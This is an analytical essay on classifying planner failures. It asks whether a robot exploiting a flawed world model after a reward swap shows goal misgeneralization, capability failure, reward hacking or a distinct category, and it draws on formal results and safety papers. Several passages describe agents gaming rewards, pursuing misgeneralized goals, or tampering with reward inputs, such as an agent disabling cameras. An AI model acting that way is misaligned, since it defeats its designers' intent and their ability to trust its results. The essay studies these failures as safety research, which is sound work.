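Someone watching the partition robot sees it take the shortest path to the glass from any starting point and break it, but can't see its imagined returns or the reward in its code. If they then learned that the engineers wanted the robot at bay B, they might well conclude that it had a different goal. The planners that Tian and colleagues studied can give the same impression. In one example the agent ends up on the wrong side of a wall, and in another a robot arm drops a cube far from its target.

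The case for calling model exploitation a goal failure starts from an observer who infers an agent's goal from its behavior. Langosco and colleagues inferred the CoinRun agents' goal, "go right", from where the agents went, not from their weights. A consistent observer would treat the robot in the same way.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the "intended objective", which is the reward the designers meant, from the "behavioral objective", which is the reward the agent appears to optimize. Informally, goal misgeneralization occurs when these differ and a capable agent gets little reward as a result. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they use a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

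The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain the same system either mechanically or through beliefs and desires, and that one explanation often works better. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo picks strong moves even without search. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

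Orseau and colleagues call a system an "agent" if a goal explains its behavior better and a "device" if a fixed rule for reacting to inputs does. The observer records a trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of observations and actions, and computes two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over candidate rewards R
- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over candidate devices d

Here η is the observer's prior weight on each candidate. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the system is an agent with probability p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

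Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with four colored balloons. Their candidate explanations were agents that each pursue one balloon and sometimes choose a wrong move, and devices that react only to the last move and the contents of the next cell. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behavior | As a device | As an agent |
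|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A fairly clumsy policy can therefore still count as an agent. Under the formal definition by Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its trajectories there.

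The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. If a trajectory went directly to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the probability that it came from an agent was 0.9999. For trajectories that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized path, the probability was 0.07. The researchers generated these trajectories to illustrate the two failures, so the result tests the formula more than it provides evidence about trained systems. They also concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

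### Applying the test to the partition robot

Langosco and colleagues don't discuss planners with swapped rewards, but their definition is easy to apply to one. The partition robot earns nothing, so its reward is low. Suppose it moves on a grid with four possible moves, has exactly one best move at each step for any destination, and reaches the glass after three moves. Orseau and colleagues average over all possible error rates, from an agent that always picks the best move to one that never does. If the goal is the glass, all three moves were best, and their formula gives the path a probability of 1/4. If the goal is bay B, the best route is the corridor, so all three moves were wrong and the probability is 1/4 × (1/3)³, or 1/108. The path is therefore 27 times as likely if the goal is the glass, and a second trip of the same length would raise the ratio to 729.

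Treating the robot as a device might explain one straight drive about as well as treating it as an agent, because "keep moving forward" is a simple rule. But if the robot starts from many places and turns several corners to reach the same partition, a rule that depends only on the next cell will have difficulty reproducing its paths. The verdict would then be "agent with another goal", which makes the crash a goal failure.

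This calculation assumes the hypothetical agent knows the glass is solid. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent's model of its environment to be imperfect, although the agents in their experiments had a correct one. If the observer gives the hypothetical agent the robot's own world model, the route through the glass becomes the best route to bay B. The path then also has a probability of 1/4 if the goal is bay B, so further trips to the glass can't help the observer tell the two goals apart.

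This would still be goal misgeneralization under the formal definition, which requires only low reward and agent-like behavior. It doesn't require the best-fitting reward to differ from the intended one. A robot that is trying to reach bay B, as its engineers intended, could therefore meet the formal definition but not the informal one. This looks like a gap in the formal definition rather than evidence that the robot has the wrong goal.

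The verdict also changes when the failures fit no simple goal. The Wall problems that Tian and colleagues tested had many starts and goals, and the agent's final position would probably depend on both, so no single destination is likely to explain all the failures. A more complicated goal might explain them, but it wouldn't be on a list of candidate goals that contained only single squares. An observer using such a list could easily classify the planner as a device, and the same kind of model error would then be a capability failure.

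Even the same path can be classified differently depending on the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues had their system head for one balloon and then turn towards another. When they assumed a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, far worse than the device explanation at 64.5. When they allowed for an occasional change of goal, the agent explanation scored 30.3, far better than the device explanation. A robot that drives up to the glass, replans and retreats to the corridor would raise the same problem. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, and their subtitle calls the definition of agency "relative".

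*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores behavior by how much better than chance we can predict it by assuming that the system optimizes a given utility function. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a mouse that always goes to it scores 0.69, the maximum.

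Suppose the partition robot makes a single choice between the glass and the corridor, and always chooses the glass. Judged by the real effects of its actions, it always picks the worse way to reach bay B. It still scores 0.69 for the bay B reward, because the measure gives consistent minimizing the same score as consistent maximizing. MacDermott and colleagues mention that minimizers could be given a negative score instead, and the robot would then appear to be avoiding bay B. If the corridor were closed, so that no action could get the robot to bay B, its score for bay B would be zero however directly it headed there. They prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards a utility it cannot affect. For a planner with a false model, these results describe what its actions achieve and are weak evidence of what it was trying to do.

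### Planners that set their own targets

So far the wrong goal exists only in the observer's explanation, but some planners contain one explicitly. They search over states to aim for as well as actions. A learned model, the generator, proposes these states, and the planner chooses among them. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) calls this "target-assisted planning". Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives a fuller account of the same work.

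A target is worth the reward that the agent collects on the way plus the discounted value of the state where it ends up. Many planners treat every target they generate as reachable, so they use the value of the target itself. An impossible target can then get a high score. Zhao and colleagues call such targets "hallucinated" and plans that rely on them "delusional".

Their main test environment is a grid game called SwordShieldMonster, in which the agent must avoid lava and pick up both a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster. Some hallucinated targets can never occur, such as a picture of the game with no agent in it. Others are possible states that the agent can no longer reach. For example, the agent can't drop the sword, so after picking it up, it can't return to a state without it. The generator produced impossible targets about 3% of the time and targets unreachable from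 the current state about 5% of the time.

Those rates are high enough to matter for LEAP, one of the planners tested, which uses the cross-entropy method to look for the shortest chain of subgoals leading to the final goal. If 8% of proposals are unreachable and the errors are independent, a random chain of five subgoals contains at least one about a third of the time. The search makes this more likely, because an unreachable subgoal can act as a shortcut. LEAP passes the first subgoal of the winning chain to a lower-level policy, which tries to reach it, so an error in a learned model can become an explicit target that nobody intended.

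Zhao and colleagues left the generator unchanged and added an evaluator that learns how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. Each time the agent takes a step, the estimate for the earlier state moves towards one plus the estimate for the next state. The next state's estimate is set to zero if the agent has reached the target and to infinity if the episode has ended without success, so estimates for unreachable targets keep growing. The evaluator outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps, so the planner can reject targets that the agent is unlikely to reach in time.

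The evaluator needs training examples of unreachable targets, or it could develop delusions of its own. Planners of this kind usually learn only from targets that the agent reached in the same episode. Zhao and colleagues took half the evaluator's training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator.

Zhao ran eight sets of experiments with 20 random seeds each. In SwordShieldMonster, a planner called Skipper was trained on 50 layouts and tested on new ones, some with more lava and some with less. With the evaluator attached, Skipper chose hallucinated targets significantly less often and succeeded more often on the new layouts. LEAP improved too, although it had failed so often on the full 12-by-12 grid that Zhao used an 8-by-8 grid to get results that could be analyzed. The evaluator also helped Dyna, an older method that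 learns from imagined transitions, by discarding transitions to unreachable states. Zhao lists the reliance on grid worlds as the main limitation.

Zhao is one of the few authors to explicitly relate errors of this kind to both types of misgeneralization. The thesis associates capability misgeneralization with how competently an agent pursues its targets, and goal misgeneralization with whether those targets are valid. On this view, reducing hallucinations reduces goal misgeneralization. Correcting false beliefs about what is reachable reduces both types, because an agent must understand its own abilities to judge a target, and better judgment leaves it with fewer bad targets to pursue. Zhao adds that the work was "not established on this perspective", so this is an after-the-fact interpretation of the results. The experiments didn't measure the two types of failure separately.

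Langosco and colleagues count the pursuit of useless means as goal misgeneralization, so an intermediate target can be a wrong goal even though it is only a means. They trained an agent to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It seems to have acquired a lasting preference for keys, whereas a planner gives up a hallucinated target as soon as the evaluator rejects it, because it selected the target only for its predicted value. The lower-level policy has the wrong goal, but it got that goal from a planner that had the right goal and a false belief.

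The partition robot searches over actions and has no generator. If it had one, it might propose "the far side of the glass, within three steps" as a target. That place exists and the robot could reach it along the corridor, so only the time limit is wrong. Zhao defines feasibility relative to a number of steps, so this target would be infeasible within three steps but feasible within ten.

### When the planner learns what to maximize

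The case for a goal failure is stronger when part of the planner's score is learned in training. In the CoinRun experiments, for example, an actor network chose the moves and a critic network estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to value the end wall instead of the coin.

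The actor and the critic had learned different things. In the test with the permeable wall, the actor ran straight past the place the critic valued most. A planner that scored its predicted states with this critic would presumably head for the wall and stay there. A better world model wouldn't help, just as it didn't help the robot whose learned reward model favored parking at the fire exit. In both cases the quantity the planner maximizes has generalized wrongly, and we can find the wrong goal inside the system without relying on an observer's interpretation.

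A hand-written reward can't generalize wrongly in this sense. The formula "1 at bay B, 0 elsewhere" stays the same in unfamiliar conditions, and if its input is a false prediction, the error is in the prediction.

### Looking for a second goal

If the partition robot has a hand-written reward and no generated targets, a second goal is hard to locate. One candidate is imagined return, which the planner maximizes. Imagined return ranks plans differently from true return, so in a sense the planner pursues an objective that its engineers didn't choose. But the same could be said of anyone who acts on a false prediction, such as a traveler who runs for a train without knowing it was canceled, and that traveler's goal is still to catch the train.

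The objection also draws support from Langosco and colleagues, who write that capabilities "roughly correspond to" understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward function. By that standard, the robot has the right goal but lacks a capability. Like Shah and colleagues, they also expect a misgeneralized goal to have accompanied success in training, and driving into glass never did.

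Defenders of the behavioral view can reply that we attribute goals to a system based on what it reliably brings about, regardless of where its code stores them. We say that AlphaGo's policy network has the goal of winning, although none of its weights specifies that goal. If a system can have a goal that doesn't appear in its code, then a goal's appearance there shouldn't be enough to show that the system has it.

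This reply works better for a robot whose world model confuses bay B with bay C. When the engineers name bay B, the robot drives to bay C from any starting point, goes around obstacles and parks. A warehouse worker who had seen this a few times would predict the robot's behavior better by assuming it was going to C than by consulting the reward function. The behavior fits a simple goal, and unlike the crash into the glass, it doesn't end in an obvious breakdown.

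But finding a goal that fits a system's behavior is too easy to prove much. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) attributes goals and beliefs in pairs. Each pair consists of an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that it supposedly wants to bring about. A pair is permissible if the system's behavior would be optimal for bringing about that event in that environment. The paper shows that every system has at least one permissible pair, though it may be trivial, and that there are usually several. For the partition robot, "wants bay B and believes the glass is passable" and "wants to reach the glass and believes it is solid" can both be permissible.

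Other results show that we can keep either the goal or the world model fixed and change the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that we can recast any case of model exploitation as reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent fails at a set of goals, we can construct a different world model in which it counts as competent at those goals.

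A proposed second goal therefore has to predict other behavior as well as the failures that prompted it. "Reach the glass" predicts the partition robot's trips to bay B, but it predicts the wrong destination when the engineers send the robot back to bay A. "Go wherever the engineers say, as if glass were open space" predicts the right destination in both cases.

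## The case for a category of its own

The partition robot's crash also resembles reward hacking, in which an agent gains high reward under a flawed reward function while doing badly by the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. That agent did collect the points, whereas the partition robot earns nothing, even by the reward function in its own code. The intuitive reason for giving model exploitation its own category is that the robot searches well for something its engineers want, yet fails by its own standard.

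*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* provides a more formal reason. It defines exploitation mathematically, in parallel with an existing definition of reward hacking, and then examines how far the two phenomena behave alike.

### Two rankings that disagree

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing two reward functions, such as the true one and a simplified proxy, over a set of policies the agent might adopt. The two are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is incomplete, yet it never ranks a truly worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

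Model exploitation has the same form, with two transition models in place of two reward functions. In the table, J(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, and the subscript shows which reward or transition model determines it.

| | Reward hacking | Model exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The environment | The task, including its reward |
| Compared | Rewards R and R′ | Transition models T and T′ |
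| Condition | J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π) | J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π) |

For the partition robot, T is the real world, T′ is the learned model, π is the route along the corridor and π′ is the route through the glass, which wrongly scores higher in the model.

This definition depends only on how the model ranks plans. A model that doubled the value of every plan would be badly wrong, but it would still count as safe because the planner would choose the best plan anyway.

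The definition also depends on the reward, which makes it well suited to reward swaps. Suppose the robot can choose only the direct route to bay A, the route through the glass, or the corridor. Under the old reward, the real world and the model agree completely, since the direct route is worth 0.729 and the others nothing in both. Under the new reward, the same pair is exploitable. Engineers who found no exploitation before the swap would have to check again afterwards.

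### Why nearly every imperfect model qualifies

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result from policies that may change over time to policies that follow the same rule at every step, as long as the policy set contains an open subset. This means the set must include some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

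Under the theorem, every pair of models is exploitable unless at least one is "trivial" (it gives every policy in the set the same value) or the two are "equivalent" (they rank all the policies identically).

The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. Under each model, some direction of change raises the policy's value fastest. If the two models' directions differ, some change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. A small step along that change and a small step in the opposite direction then give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. Such pairs are absent only if the models' directions match throughout the open subset. But a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so a match in a small region extends to the whole space of policies. The two models would then rank all policies identically, so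 they would be equivalent.

This covers models that would never cause a crash. If the partition robot's model gives the glass only a 0.5 chance of being passable, the planner correctly takes the corridor. But consider two policies that choose their route at random. The first takes the corridor half the time and otherwise goes to bay A, where it earns nothing under the new reward. This policy is worth 0.17 both in the model and in reality. The second drives at the glass 60% of the time and otherwise goes to bay A, which is worth 0.20 in the model and nothing in reality. The model ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so it counts as exploitable, even though a planner looking for the best policy would choose neither.

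Such reversals occur even among near-optimal policies, because the set of these policies also contains an open subset. If a policy is well within some margin of the best, a small enough change to its probabilities keeps it within that margin. For example, one robot might take the corridor 90% of the time and otherwise go to bay A, while another takes the corridor 88% of the time and otherwise drives at the glass. The first is actually better, by 0.314 to 0.307, but the second scores higher under the same 0.5 model, by 0.346 to 0.314.

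This mistake lowers the true return by only 0.007. If "near-optimal" means within 0.05 of the best true return, no reversal inside the set can lower it by more than 0.05. But a planner finds policies that are near-optimal according to its model, and for those the theorem applies with no such limit on the loss. In the original example, the route through the glass has the highest predicted return but a true return of zero.

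The theorem therefore proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will choose the wrong member of it. Skalse and colleagues make the same concession about reward hacking, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* likewise expects small, rare reversals to matter little in practice.

### Rewriting a false belief as a bad reward

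Although the definitions are separate, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. The proof uses visit counts, which are how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each visit count by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's value.

To build the second reward, we take the real-world visit counts of the policy that the model wrongly prefers and subtract those of the better policy:

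R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

This reward is positive for whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. The worse policy therefore gets a higher return under it, by the sum of the squared differences in the two policies' visit counts, which is always positive. The original reward ranks the policies in the opposite order, so the two rewards are hackable.

Suppose the partition robot reaches the glass partition after three steps and stays there, while a robot that takes the corridor parks at bay B after ten. The discounted count of steps is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …, or 7.29, at the partition and 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ + …, or 3.49, at bay B. The rewritten reward therefore gives +7.29 for each step at the partition and −3.49 for each step at bay B, with smaller positive and negative rewards along the two routes. A robot with this reward and a perfect world model would head for the partition.

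The construction is weak evidence that exploitation is reward hacking, because it never uses the false model. It needs only two policies, one of which is really better, so it works for any inferior choice. Suppose a robot with a perfect model took a bad route because its search stopped too early. We could write a reward that favors that route in the same way, but we wouldn't conclude that the robot had been hacking its reward.

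The conversion doesn't always work in reverse. Suppose one reward function gives 1 each time an agent presses a red button, and another gives 1 each time it presses a green one. With γ = 0.9, always pressing red has a return of 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and always pressing green does the opposite, so the two rewards are hackable. But no error in a world model could reverse the ranking of these policies under either reward, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens after the agent presses a button. So the relations are distinct, at least in the sense that a reward can be wrong in a task where no false prediction could mislead the agent.

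### Choosing from a fixed list of plans

The main theorem does not cover a planner that picks from a fixed list of plans, because a finite set of policies has no open subset. Reward hacking and model exploitation differ more for such a planner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is a proxy reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently without reversing any pair. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that treats some policies as equal but reverses no pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

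This argument doesn't apply to transition models. Values depend linearly on the reward, and we can reverse the sign of any reward. But transition probabilities can't be negative, and changing one can affect every later step.

A counterexample in the same paper shows that the guarantee also fails. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and in each state one of its two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third repeats one action that is rewarded in only one of the states. However the actions change the agent's state, the first policy gets the most reward, the second gets none, and the third falls in between. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies the same way, so no model's ranking can differ from the true one, even harmlessly.

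The paper presents this as an unfortunate result, since the conditions that guarantee a harmless proxy reward don't guarantee a harmless inaccurate model. For a planner, however, the example is benign, because no false prediction could lead it to the wrong choice among these policies. The example shows that the theory of exploitation differs from that of reward hacking, but not that exploitation is harder to avoid on finite sets.

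Some inaccuracies in the partition example are harmless. If the robot chooses among its three routes and its model gives the glass any chance between 0 and 0.53, the model ranks the glass above bay A, though both actually earn nothing. It still ranks the corridor first and does not reverse the true order of any pair. The paper leaves open whether there is a general rule for which finite sets allow this.

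### Goal failures as exploitation

In its discussion of related work, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also mentions, under the name "objective robustness", the kind of failure that Langosco and colleagues demonstrated in CoinRun. It suggests that we can view such failures as exploitation of "a training-time model of the deployment distribution".

On this view, the training levels correspond to the model and the test levels to reality. In training, a policy that runs straight to the end of the level beats one that looks around for the coin, because looking takes a little time. The ranking reverses in testing, as the definition requires, because the coin may be anywhere.

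CoinRun fits the formal definition only loosely. The coin's position is part of the starting state, and the definition assumes that both models share the same distribution of starting states. We could get around this by adding an imaginary first step that draws a level at random. More importantly, the CoinRun agents followed a trained policy rather than searching a learned model for a plan.

If we accept the comparison anyway, exploitation is no longer a third category beside capability and goal failures, because it includes the standard example of a goal failure. The definition allows this, since it describes two rankings that disagree but doesn't specify whether a planner's belief, a set of training levels or a simulator produced the wrong one.

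### How accurate a model would have to be

Because exact agreement is too strict a requirement, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines ε-exploitation, which counts a reversal only if, under each model, the better policy's value exceeds the other's by more than ε. This relaxed definition leads to the paper's most practical result, a "safe horizon" within which such reversals can't occur.

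Assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's worst error, measured by finding the state and action for which the model and the real world differ most in the probability they give to any set of next states. The safe horizon is

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is no longer than H, the model and the real world never disagree by more than ε in both directions. Solving for δ gives the largest error allowed for a planner with effective horizon h, which is ε / ((h − 1)(h − ε)). With h = 10 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.2 / (9 × 9.8), or about 0.0023.

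| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Largest model error that rules out reversals above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0023 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00002 |

For long horizons, planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The partition robot's model has an error of 0.9, because it assigns a probability of 0.9 to something that never happens. That is about 400 times the limit for its horizon. With that error, the safe horizon is only 1.2 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.18. The robot's reversal exceeds 0.2 in both directions, with a gap of 0.24 in the model and 0.35 in reality.

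In the worst case, no looser limit on the model's error would be enough. The paper proves this with an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state with no reward and no exit. One action is safe and the other has a probability δ of causing a fall at each step, but the model swaps the two. If δ is 0.0023 and the effective horizon is 10, the safe action is worth 10 and the risky one 9.8. An error of roughly 1 in 440 can therefore produce a reversal of 0.2.

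Most models will have smaller reversals than the worst case the theorem allows. In the paper's two exploitable examples with a horizon of 10, the largest reversals are 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's upper bounds are 8.79 and 8.52. For the partition robot, the largest reversal is 0.24 and the bound is 8.9. This gap is partly because the theorem allows a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of up to 10, whereas the robot collects a reward only once.

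The guarantee is useful for reward swaps because its formula contains no reward. A model accurate enough to meet the limit would stay within it under any new reward between 0 and 1. If the new reward ranged from 0 to 100, the same model could produce reversals 100 times as large. Showing that a model meets the limit is difficult because δ is the worst error over every state and action, including those missing from the training data, so a low average prediction error isn't enough.

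Shortening the horizon doesn't necessarily keep the robot away from the glass either. At γ = 0.5, the model's estimated value is 0.056 for the route through the glass and 0.001 for the corridor, so the robot still crashes. The reversal is tiny by the paper's measure because the robot loses only 0.001 of discounted reward. The damage to the glass doesn't count because the reward doesn't penalize it.

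### Older ways of sorting the same failure

Researchers had been sorting failures of this kind for years before exploitation had a formal definition. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, separate how well an agent does by its own utility function from how far that function departs from its designer's. They call the first "µ-intelligence", where µ is the actual environment, and prove that

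true value ≥ µ-intelligence − misalignment

True value is the utility the designer can expect from the agent. Everitt and Hutter don't discuss a planner with a swapped reward, but the partition robot is easy to classify under their definitions. If its reward matches what the engineers want, its misalignment is zero. Its false belief leads it to a plan that earns nothing in the actual environment, so the loss is in µ-intelligence, which agrees with the capability view.

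Everitt and Hutter do give one kind of intelligence deficit its own name. An agent with the right utility function may fail to consider that its utility function could change, and so do nothing to protect it. They call this "meta-misalignment" and say that we can see such an agent either as incompetent or as indifferent to the corruption of its goals. They single it out because an agent whose utility function has changed may go on to work against the original one, whereas most other accidents leave things roughly as they would have been without the agent. The partition robot breaks the glass and stops, so its failure looks more like an ordinary accident.

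A later paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), helps to separate exploitation from another neighboring problem. It studies agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward, either by altering the reward function itself or by corrupting the information that the function receives about the world. The second kind of tampering resembles the case of the partition robot, whose reward function scores a false prediction, but a tampering agent gets the reward it was after and the robot doesn't. For example, a surveillance agent that is rewarded for seeing less crime can disable its cameras and go on collecting reward. When the partition robot hits the glass, its reward function receives accurate information and gives no reward.

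Another approach is to classify failures by mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for it. They distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high measure also selects for noise in it.
- **Extremal:** selection leads into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
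- **Causal:** intervening changes the relationship between the measure and the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure.

Model exploitation fits Goodhart's law easily if we treat imagined return as the measure and true return as the goal. A planner that picks the highest of 9,000 slightly wrong return predictions is a regressional case. The partition robot is closer to an extremal case, because its model's predictions were accurate around bay A and the new reward led it somewhere they weren't. Manheim and Garrabrant call an extremal case "model insufficiency" when it results from a relationship learned on limited data. The adversarial type fits badly, despite the name "adversarial plan", because no second agent is working against the engineers unless we count the planner itself.

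The remedy depends on the mechanism. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional errors are easier to handle, because a planner can discount high estimates to allow for the noise it expects. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate, because they can appear abruptly. By this standard, "model exploitation" is too broad a category because it combines two problems that need different treatment. It is also too narrow, because a flawed reward can fail by the same mechanisms as a flawed world model.

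More recent work doesn't agree on a grouping either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways misalignment can arise, goal misgeneralization and goal misspecification. In the second, the goal a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The partition robot fits neither, unless we count the lack of a penalty for broken glass as a misspecified goal. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) instead attributes alignment failures to the agent's misspecified model of the world, and proposes that engineers shape the agent's beliefs rather than concentrate on its rewards. On that view, the partition robot's false belief about glass would be a source of misalignment.

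### From a definition to a category

A precise definition makes exploitation easier to study, but it doesn't settle whether safety researchers need a separate category for it. The formal relation is between two models, and it can hold when nothing goes wrong. For example, it holds for the robot whose model gives the glass a 0.5 chance, even though that robot always takes the corridor. A category of failures would need at least two further conditions: the planner chose its plan because of the reversal, and the choice did real damage.

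With those conditions added, the category would have some practical value. It would remind engineers that a correct reward and a low average prediction error are not enough, and that each time they change the reward, they need to check the world model's accuracy in the states where the new reward leads the planner. Calling the crash a "capability failure" conveys little of this, because the label also covers a robot that spins in place. "Goal failure" could be worse, since it might lead engineers to rewrite a correct reward.

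But the new label, "model exploitation", describes how a failure came about, through a search that favored an overrated plan, while "capability failure" and "goal failure" describe what was wrong with the system. The same crash can have both kinds of label, just as pneumonia is both an infection and a lung disease. For the partition robot, which had a hand-written reward, the natural description is a capability failure that happened through model exploitation.

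The case for a separate category is weaker because exploitation can overlap with goal failure. When a planner uses a learned reward model, its search may favor plans that either the world model or the reward model overrates, and the predicted score alone doesn't show which error raised it. Engineers would still have to find out which error it was before deciding which model to correct.

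## Whether a wrong belief can be told from a wrong goal

On the capability view, the partition robot has the right goal and a false belief about glass, while on the goal view it has a goal that nobody intended. This is the first real disagreement between the two views, and watching the robot isn't enough to settle it. But its engineers can replace its model or its reward and see how its behavior changes.

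### Two robots that make the same choices

The robot's model gives the partition a 0.9 chance of being passable. A second robot could have an accurate model but a reward function that gives 1 for reaching bay B and 0.81 for reaching the glass. The glass is three steps away, so driving at it is worth 0.81 × 0.9³, or about 0.59. The first robot predicts exactly the same value for its short route to bay B. Both robots therefore drive at the glass if the corridor takes six steps or more, and both use the corridor if it takes only four. Moving the starting point doesn't distinguish them either, because each extra step before the glass multiplies both values by 0.9.

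Other errands might tell the two robots apart. On a trip to bay A, only the second robot could have a reason to visit the glass. But if we stipulate that the glass is worth 0.81 only on trips to bay B, the robots behave the same again. If there were another bay farther behind the glass, we would need another number for trips to it. This looks contrived. The simpler explanation is that the robot wants to go where its engineers send it and is wrong about glass, though that explanation may not be right.

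Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't settle whether an agent has a wrong belief or a wrong goal. They are mainly concerned with inferring what people want, but their argument is general. They describe an agent as a reward together with a planner, by which they mean any function that turns rewards into policies. The planner covers everything that links the reward to behavior, including biases and false beliefs, so it would include the partition robot's world model.

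For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three odd explanations that fit any behavior. For the partition robot, they would be:

- The robot wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behavior whatever the reward.
- The robot earns 1 for every action it actually takes and 0 for any other, and its planner always picks the highest immediate reward.
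- The robot loses 1 for every action it actually takes and 0 for any other, and its planner always picks the lowest immediate reward.

An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits the robot's behavior contains enough information to compute its policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The odd explanations consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the planner's response to it adds little complexity and leaves the behavior unchanged. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a robot that wants to reach bay B from one that wants to avoid it but plans against its own goal.

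This argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behavior are more complex than the odd ones, but they support this only with qualitative arguments. The conjecture may not hold for the robot. The shortest description of the robot's behavior could be its own code, and then the true explanation would be among the simplest. The odd explanations would still be about as simple, because they need only a few more lines.

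More observation wouldn't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows the agent's entire policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what an agent is likely to want or how it is likely to go wrong. They note that people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

A commenter in an online discussion of robots that plan by search pointed out that if a robot's search falls short and we treat its behavior as optimal, we infer a different reward from the one its programmers gave it. This way, we could redescribe every capability failure as a goal failure. The commenter thought this went too far, because we usually have more information than behavior alone, and we can run experiments such as retraining the system a little.

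### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

Knowing the goal in some tasks can help tell a wrong belief from a wrong goal. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use tasks with known rewards to infer what a person believes about the effects of actions. They assume that the more valuable an action would be if the person's beliefs were true, the more likely the person is to take it. Their algorithm searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely, then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

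We can't identify a person's beliefs from a single task, even if we know their goal. If they are trying to reach a target, we can explain any action by supposing that they expected it to lead straight there. Observing several tasks rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce.

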